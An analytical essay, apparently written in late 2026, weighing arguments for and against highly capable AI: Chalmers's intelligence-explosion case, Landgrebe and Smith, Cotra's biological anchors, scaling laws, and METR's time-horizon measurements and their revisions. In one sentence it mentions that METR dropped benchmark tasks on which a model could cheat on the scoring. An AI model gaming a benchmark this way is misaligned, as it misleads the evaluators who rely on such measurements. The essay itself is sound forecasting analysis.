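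Much depends on this thesis. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, on some reasonable scale, and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. Then 49 generations are enough, because $1.1^{49}$ is a little over 100. If instead the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the product $1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \ldots$ never gets past about 1.21, so even after a million generations the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than people.

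Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they will prevent large gains. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This example is more an illustration than evidence, and in 2010 nobody had data on how much one generation of AI helps to build the next.

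The argument also works without a single scale of intelligence. It needs an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Rapid gains in programming would matter much less if they brought no improvement in medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are linked, though he calls this an open question. He thinks that if no intelligence explosion happens, the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, will have chosen not to continue.

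### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) make the most sweeping denial that people can build such machines, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system such as the human brain. They do not appeal to anything non-physical. Simon (2023), who reviewed the book, calls the claim about modelling the linchpin of its main argument.

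Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, since $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But one gambler who plays for a long time will see about as many good rounds as bad ones, and each pair of one good and one bad round multiplies the wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with a dollar would have about $131 on average, while a typical gambler would have half a cent.

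Machine learning adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. The usual theory guarantees good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing this mix, so a model's excellent record in training does not guarantee how it will perform later.

This is a weakness of trained models, but a lack of guarantees doesn't show that capable machines are impossible. People have no guarantee either when they meet something new. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to the unexpected without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But they are also strict materialists, so they must accept that some arrangement of matter has this ability. They deny that computation could reproduce it.

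Landgrebe and Smith also object to the emulation argument that, even if physics allows a computer to simulate any physical system, someone would have to supply the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, more than anyone can measure. This is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to Chalmers's argument as a whole, because he requires only approximate patterns of behavior. The evolutionary argument doesn't need a model of the brain, since evolution worked without one. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that evolution produced organisms rather than algorithms, and that training on data only gives huge implicit models with the same limits.

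The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book sets the wrong target. A self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who don't predict traffic perfectly either. Human intelligence covers a wide range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

Rapaport also separates two claims that the book tends to treat as one. The first is that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and the second is that no mathematics ever could. Only the second would make capable machines impossible, and it needs a proof. Turing gave such a proof for the halting problem, showing that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith instead argue that the necessary advance would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and cite leading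 physicists who ruled it out. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests built on new, constantly changing material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 counts against the plain reading of this prediction. However, those puzzles follow fixed rules, and Landgrebe and Smith have always accepted that mathematics can handle systems with fixed rules. A conversation or a business negotiation would be a better test of their view. They concede that flaws in existing benchmarks do not prove that general intelligence is impossible.

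### Is the learning problem too hard?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant almost everything Chalmers says about brains but reject the forecast. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so that some algorithm behaves as people do, but they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly find it by machine learning. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

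They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited length that chooses a humanlike behavior more often than chance would. Let $s$ be a situation, $A(s)$ the program's response, $B$ the set of all behaviors and $B_s$ the set of behaviors that a person might show in $s$. The program succeeds if

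$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n),$$

where $n$ measures how complex the situations are and $\epsilon(n)$ is a margin that may shrink as $n$ grows, but not too fast. For example, if a person might show 5 of 100 behaviors, random choice succeeds 5% of the time and Ingenia's program has to do somewhat better.

The paper's theorem is that this task is intractable (formally, NP-hard). Nobody knows a general method for solving NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as the problems grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof connects Ingenia's task to a problem already known to be intractable, deciding whether a short program can predict a set of yes-or-no labels perfectly or whether no short program can do better than guessing. If Ingenia had a method that always worked, she could use it to solve the labels problem too, so no such method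 can be feasible.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies an error in that connection. The labels can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources built to be unlearnable. Human behavior is one particular source, and it is highly structured. For example, someone modeling a chess player's moves can rule out every illegal move in advance. Ingenia's method might therefore work on human behavior but fail on the strange cases that the proof needs. If the task does require a method that works on every source, the theorem is correct but no longer concerns human behavior in particular.

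To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning then "proves" that no program can learn to classify those images, yet programs learned to do so years ago. It would also "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

The ImageNet programs succeeded partly because their design suited photographs. Researchers call such a built-in leaning an inductive bias. A proof about human behavior would have to account for the possibility that an inductive bias suited to that behavior exists. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone will find one, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

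Language models give another reason for doubt. The formula sets a very low bar for success, and the models choose plausible next words far more often than chance would, which looks like success at this kind of task. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues say that, for this reason, the performance of current systems cannot scale up. But the proof doesn't establish that human behavior is one of the hard cases, so people have to test whether performance scales up.

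### Biological anchors: a date without a benchmark

The arguments so far support the possibility of capable machines but give no date for them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate a date from the same starting point in a report known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute nature had used to produce a capable mind, and then when somebody would be able to afford a training run of that size. That year depends on the price of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and how much companies are willing to spend.

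The simplest of her anchors is a human lifetime. Suppose the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Someone who is 32 has lived for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so growing up and learning a profession takes about

$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is based on the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, which Cotra estimated at around 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Other anchors lie between these two and are based on the computation needed to train an artificial network as large as a brain.

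Developers have already passed the lifetime figure. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025.

How much this means depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed, which is very uncertain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which is far more sceptical about timing, estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Even at the lower rate, a brain would perform 10<sup>29</sup> operations in a lifetime.

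| Training run | Compared with a lifetime of 10<sup>24</sup> | Compared with a lifetime of 10<sup>29</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | about a third | 1/300,000 |
| GPT-4 | 20 times | 1/5,000 |
| Grok 4 | 500 times | 1/200 |

If the lower brain estimate is right, these runs show that a lifetime's worth of compute is not enough to produce a machine as capable as an adult with current methods. GPT-4 could not do most of what a 32-year-old professional can do, although its training used twenty times as much compute as that person's brain had. On the same assumption, the shortfall must come from the algorithms, the data or the way the model practises, since a brain manages with less compute. Chalmers made a similar point about software in 2010. Brains also start life with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, which the lifetime anchor leaves out. Cotra gave the anchor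 little weight.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the biological anchors report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), while agreeing with most of the criticism. He accepted that the method treats compute as the only major obstacle, and that there are probably others. He also accepted that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way the method assumes, by one enormous run of trial and error. Instead, he expected narrow systems to earn money, attract investment and data, and gradually take on more of the work.

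He contrasted the method with climate models, which try to include every major factor and produce a best guess. Cotra's report leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so it can't identify the most likely year, but he thought it could still show which forecasts would be hard to defend. The report projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They will also have had forty years to work on everything else.

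| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

These bounds are very wide, and compute alone doesn't produce them. Karnofsky says he would be "mildly surprised" if there were no transformative AI by 2060. He would normally translate that into a chance of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay on his side. The compute projection gives him a reason to think one obstacle will be gone by then. He relies on his own judgment that four decades are probably enough for the others, and the projection gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks the missing algorithms could take two centuries to find.

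### From "possible" to "expected"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show how different thinking AGI is possible can be from expecting it by a particular date. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Both thought AGI was possible and eventually likely. But the Open Philanthropy essay contest they entered set a demanding threshold: by 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to include physical work and wide deployment, split it into ten steps, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

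| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
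| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

By late 2026, a little over three of the twenty years in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast had passed, and no war, pandemic, depression or law had derailed AI development. This hardly changes their overall estimate. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance of getting past the last five steps would rise from 38% to about 45%, and the overall estimate from 0.40% to 0.47%. Even this overstates the increase, because they expect the danger of war and regulation to grow as AGI gets closer.

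In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours, so the 60% estimate for the algorithms step looks a little low. The learning step is harder to judge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that many human skills take years of feedback, one attempt after another, and in April 2026 Demis Hassabis still named continuous learning as an unsolved problem. Even if both software steps were certain, the overall probability would rise only to 1.7%. Success at computer work is also weak evidence about robots.

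The cost step has the largest effect on the total. Someone who was sure of it and of the two software steps would arrive at about 10%. The 16% comes largely from estimating that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that hardware would improve by no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years. If the brain performs only 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that gap disappears, and 2023 hardware was already about cheap enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% probability to the range within 10,000 times of their estimate in either direction, but 10<sup>15</sup> lies just outside it. Much of the disagreement over this forecast therefore comes from disagreement over what the lifetime anchor shows.

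Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raise a more general problem with the method, which is that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". In principle, splitting an event into steps doesn't change its probability. If an event has a 50% chance and requires ten steps to succeed, the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, must average about 93%. For an event with a 10% chance, they must average about 79%. The average in the table is about 58%. (These are geometric means, which suit numbers that are multiplied.) Few people would give 93% to each of ten difficult-sounding steps, so a long list tends to lower the estimate whatever the true probability is.

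Part of the difficulty is imagining a world in which the earlier steps have already succeeded. If AI could do almost any desk job for less than $25 an hour, it could also do much of the engineering needed for robots, power stations and chip factories, and investors would have an enormous incentive to pay for them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took this into account and raised their estimates for chips substantially. They also doubted that AI would speed up hardware very much, because the energy efficiency of chips was already running into physical limits. These are reasonable answers, but multiplying the estimates doesn't show whether 46% for chips and 60% for robots are too low for such a world.

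The same arithmetic can also produce the opposite answer. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the case against an AI-caused point of no return by 2036 depends on many conditions all holding. All the dangerous tasks must involve long chains of action. There must be no way for AI to master any of them by generalising from easier tasks, or by splitting them into smaller ones. Nobody can develop a method that learns from much less data, and AI must not greatly speed up AI research. If someone gave each of these five conditions a 70% chance, all five would hold only 17% of the time, leaving an 83% chance of the outcome sceptics think unlikely.

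Karnofsky replied that several possible routes to transformative AI also existed in 1970 and 1990, and that they would have been a poor reason then to expect it within fifteen years. Kokotajlo answered that in 2006 the only route had been to hope for a huge breakthrough, but by 2021 there were GPT-3, image recognition and findings on how models improve with size. He admitted that he might have been just as excited in 2006 if he had been thinking about it then.

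## The case from measured trends

We can estimate when the world's population will reach ten billion by extending the line of past population. In 2021 nobody could do this for transformative AI, because researchers had no agreed quantity to plot. Karnofsky wrote in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that no metric for the "transformativeness of AI" went up regularly every year, and that he knew of no way to define one that experts wouldn't fiercely dispute.

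Karnofsky saw no reason to count on AI progressing in a way that is easy to forecast. In the convenient case, which he called "polite," an AI would pass a fourth-grade science exam one year and a fifth-grade exam soon after, and would eventually earn a PhD and do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forecasters could then predict the arrival of an AI scientist decades ahead. But computers were superhuman at chess in 1997, and in 2013 telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs was still hard enough for a public competition. AI might instead match the minds of insects, then mice, then monkeys, and so fail the fourth-grade exam until very near the end. Or it might manage anything a person can do in one second, then anything a person can do in ten. Karnofsky expected this last progression to be confusing to extrapolate, but METR later based a well-known chart on a very similar one.

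Surveying experts was the obvious substitute for a scale, but it produced inconsistent forecasts. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. Other respondents were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which should follow soon after, and their median was about 2138.

Karnofsky still thought that people could foresee an unfamiliar future by extending a measurable trend. In January 2020, hospitals were not overflowing, but anyone who extrapolated the growth in COVID-19 cases could see that they might be later. He compared such a forecast to watching water warm from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit without bubbling and predicting that it will boil at 212°. That prediction requires a way to measure temperature and a known boiling point. Researchers have since developed several ways to measure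 AI progress, but nobody has established what level on those measures would correspond to highly capable AI.

### Scaling laws

The most regular curves available in 2021 measured the prediction error of language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

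Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as any of three inputs grew: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training text, and compute. For compute $C$, the relation was roughly

$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A plot of loss against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

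Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following their fit would use about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that this was a mistake. Parameters and text should grow at the same rate, so both should increase tenfold. They fitted the loss as

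$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of size or text removes, because a writer could often have chosen a different next word.

DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.99 in the formula. To test the new recipe, Hoffmann's team used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. This raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.6% to 14.4%, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Kaplan's trend line was real, but it described a training recipe that other people then improved.

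These laws let developers estimate a larger model's loss before training it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. This is good evidence that part of AI progress is predictable.

A formula that predicts a model's loss is much weaker evidence about its abilities, because it doesn't show what a model with a given loss can do. This is partly because errors compound. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the job 13% of the time. At 99% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and nobody knows beforehand how many steps a job has or which mistakes a model can repair.

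Loss can also stay almost unchanged while abilities grow. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models before any later stages of training, expressed as perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over the same period, METR estimates that the length of software task OpenAI's best model could complete half the time rose from about four minutes to about six hours. thezvi attributes the progress in those years almost entirely to post-training (further training after the model has learned to predict text) and to models that reason at length before answering.

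The loss figures may mislead somewhat, because OpenAI split text into tokens differently over the years and tested on a small amount of held-out text. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. Still, a ninetyfold change in task length would be hard to infer from a nearly flat loss curve. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, but forecasting abilities requires measuring them more directly.

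### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the result as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

METR's original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. Tasks at the long end, such as making a trading program run thirty times faster, took eight hours. METR needed the very short tasks because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing else.

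METR then timed skilled people who knew the field but not the particular project. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and METR used the average time of the successful attempts at each task as that task's length. The choice of people matters a great deal, because on a separate set of jobs from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An hour on METR's chart therefore means the work a competent newcomer does in an hour.

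METR then gave the same tasks to the AI models, which worked as agents that could run commands on a computer, and scored the results automatically. The time a task took people was a good predictor of whether the models completed it. The models of early 2025 almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, and rarely completed those that took more than about four hours.

To turn such results into one number, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

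$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one-half, whatever $\beta$ is. The 80% horizon is the value of $t$ at which the chance is 0.8, which works out at $h \cdot 0.25^{1/\beta}$.

In the original study, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve then gives these chances:

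| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 4% |

A model with a one-hour horizon does not necessarily work for an hour, since it may finish or give up within minutes. Its success rate also does not drop abruptly on tasks that take people more than an hour.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, the highest METR had recorded, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models. The first is nearly eleven times the second, so the curve of success rate against task length was unusually flat. Claude Opus 4.5 had become better at long tasks but no more dependable at short ones, so someone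 who needed 80% reliability would have seen hardly any progress.

Finally, METR plots the horizon of each model that was the best of its time against its release date, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. To see how much the line depends on the choice of tasks, METR redraws the set at random many times, with some tasks appearing more than once and others dropping out, and repeats the calculation. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

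### The trend and its revisions

METR's original study estimated the seven-month doubling time from 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. METR extended this trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. It called this extrapolation naive. It also noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had few models from that period.

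In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, often because an instruction was confusing or a model could cheat on the scoring. It also corrected the descriptions or human completion times of 53 others. The set grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Recent progress looked faster on the revised set, but the doubling time since 2019 did not change, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

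| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The numbers in brackets are 95% intervals. The revision made the slope steeper because it lowered the early end of the line and raised the recent end. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the models themselves had not changed. METR concluded that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

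The 2023 line is therefore a better guide than the 2024 one, which looks more dramatic but is based on fewer models and has no published interval. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about sevenfold in a year, and one that doubles every seven months grows a little over threefold. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* interpreted the January figures as growth of about tenfold a year and expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027.

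The revised set soon became too easy to measure later models well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket its ability. The set had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, couldn't do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about two years of progress at the original pace. David Rein, who works on the measurements at METR, has stressed that they are "extremely noisy."

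The remedy was a harder set of tasks. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, but that models did poorly on separate tests of judgment. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

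A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. This lies between the January figures for models from 2023 and from 2024, so it shows that the slowdown some people expected had not arrived, but not that progress has sped up again. Comparing two models gives nearly the same pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the revised tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, had a horizon of about 40 hours. That is 5.3 doublings in 18 months, or one every 3.4 months. This check is crude because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the 40 hours is a loose figure based on "about a working week".

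### How much the line depends on the human times

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on how accurate the human completion times behind it are. In January, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Errors in the human times matter much less if they are proportionally the same for every task. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would double too, but the slope of the line would stay the same. The slope would change if the proportional error grew with the length of the task.

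METR treats the average time of people who completed a task as exactly known. It leaves out people who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to measure how much these choices matter. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

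This is good support for the trend, but ErnestScribbler could not test one important possibility without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times on those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the longest time horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

METR's time-horizon curve is drawn as if each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumed. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising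 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This weakens the evidence from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 began that period at about four minutes and OpenAI's o1 ended it at 40, so the models were crossing the easy stretch and the chart overstated their progress. Growth since then has been beyond 30 minutes, where the scale is more even, so the recent doublings are better evidence in this respect. But the easy stretch also shows that equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability, and nobody knows whether tasks that take weeks include another easy stretch, or one where difficulty rises much faster.

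### Other measures

METR's chart is narrow, so it helps to see whether other measures agree. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Each benchmark gets a difficulty $b$ and a number $a$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and each model gets an ability $\theta$. The expected score of the model is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

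A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Psychologists use the same method, item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. It can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they have few tests in common, as long as other models link them. METR also borrowed from item response theory, but measured difficulty by how long tasks take humans rather than inferring it from the scores.

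On this index, Epoch AI gave GPT-4 a score of about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 10 points a year, so progress has been faster lately, as on METR's chart, but there is no sign of explosive growth.

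Anthropic's results may be different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a rough doubling of pace there relative to the period between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure includes unreleased models, so outsiders cannot check it, and METR warned that the pace before 2025 may have been unusually slow.

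An index made of benchmarks reflects whatever those benchmarks have in common. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of two models at the top of the index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

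Models have exhausted hard tests quickly. Epoch AI wrote the fourth tier of its FrontierMath benchmark to be extremely difficult, and at its launch in July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell strong models apart. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected the problems and reduced the set to 43.

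Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% for the models available in March 2026 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September.

These results are strong evidence against the view that such tests would take many years to saturate, but weaker evidence that progress is accelerating. METR notes that people often build benchmarks by choosing tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero by design. Steady progress can also saturate a benchmark quickly. Under the formula for the index, a model's ability has to rise by about $5.9/a$ for its score to go from 5% to 95%. If the tasks are all about equally hard, $a$ is large, and a small, ordinary improvement takes models from solving almost none of the tasks to solving almost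 all of them.

None of these measures fully solves Karnofsky's problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of heat. He thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate curves upward on an ordinary chart and is straight on a logarithmic one, but neither shape shows whether ability is speeding up.

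This is a good reason to be suspicious of the word "exponential". The problem is less serious for a forecast of when models will complete tasks of a certain length, because task length is measured in hours, which anyone can understand. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale for the trend line, and a trend that is straight on one scale will be curved on another.

### From a working week to a working year

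Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the extrapolators' view plainly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and said that this view "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph," not in science fiction.

His straight lines mostly described the inputs to AI. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year. For outputs, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. The comparison was close to the ladder of school grades that Karnofsky had thought too convenient to rely on. METR's chart, published nine months later, added a trend line for outputs.

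Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, it would have to grow by a factor of 50, or about 5.6 doublings ($\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$). That would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 40 months if it doubles every seven.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the dates later. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's original study, it starts at 8 hours and has to double eight times.

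| Doubling time | One-year tasks, 50% success | One-year tasks, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (89 days) | January 2028 | August 2028 |
| 3.6 months | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | September 2028 | July 2029 |
| 7 months | December 2029 | April 2031 |

At the faster pace, the one-month horizon that METR's first study projected for 2028 to 2031 would arrive around April 2027.

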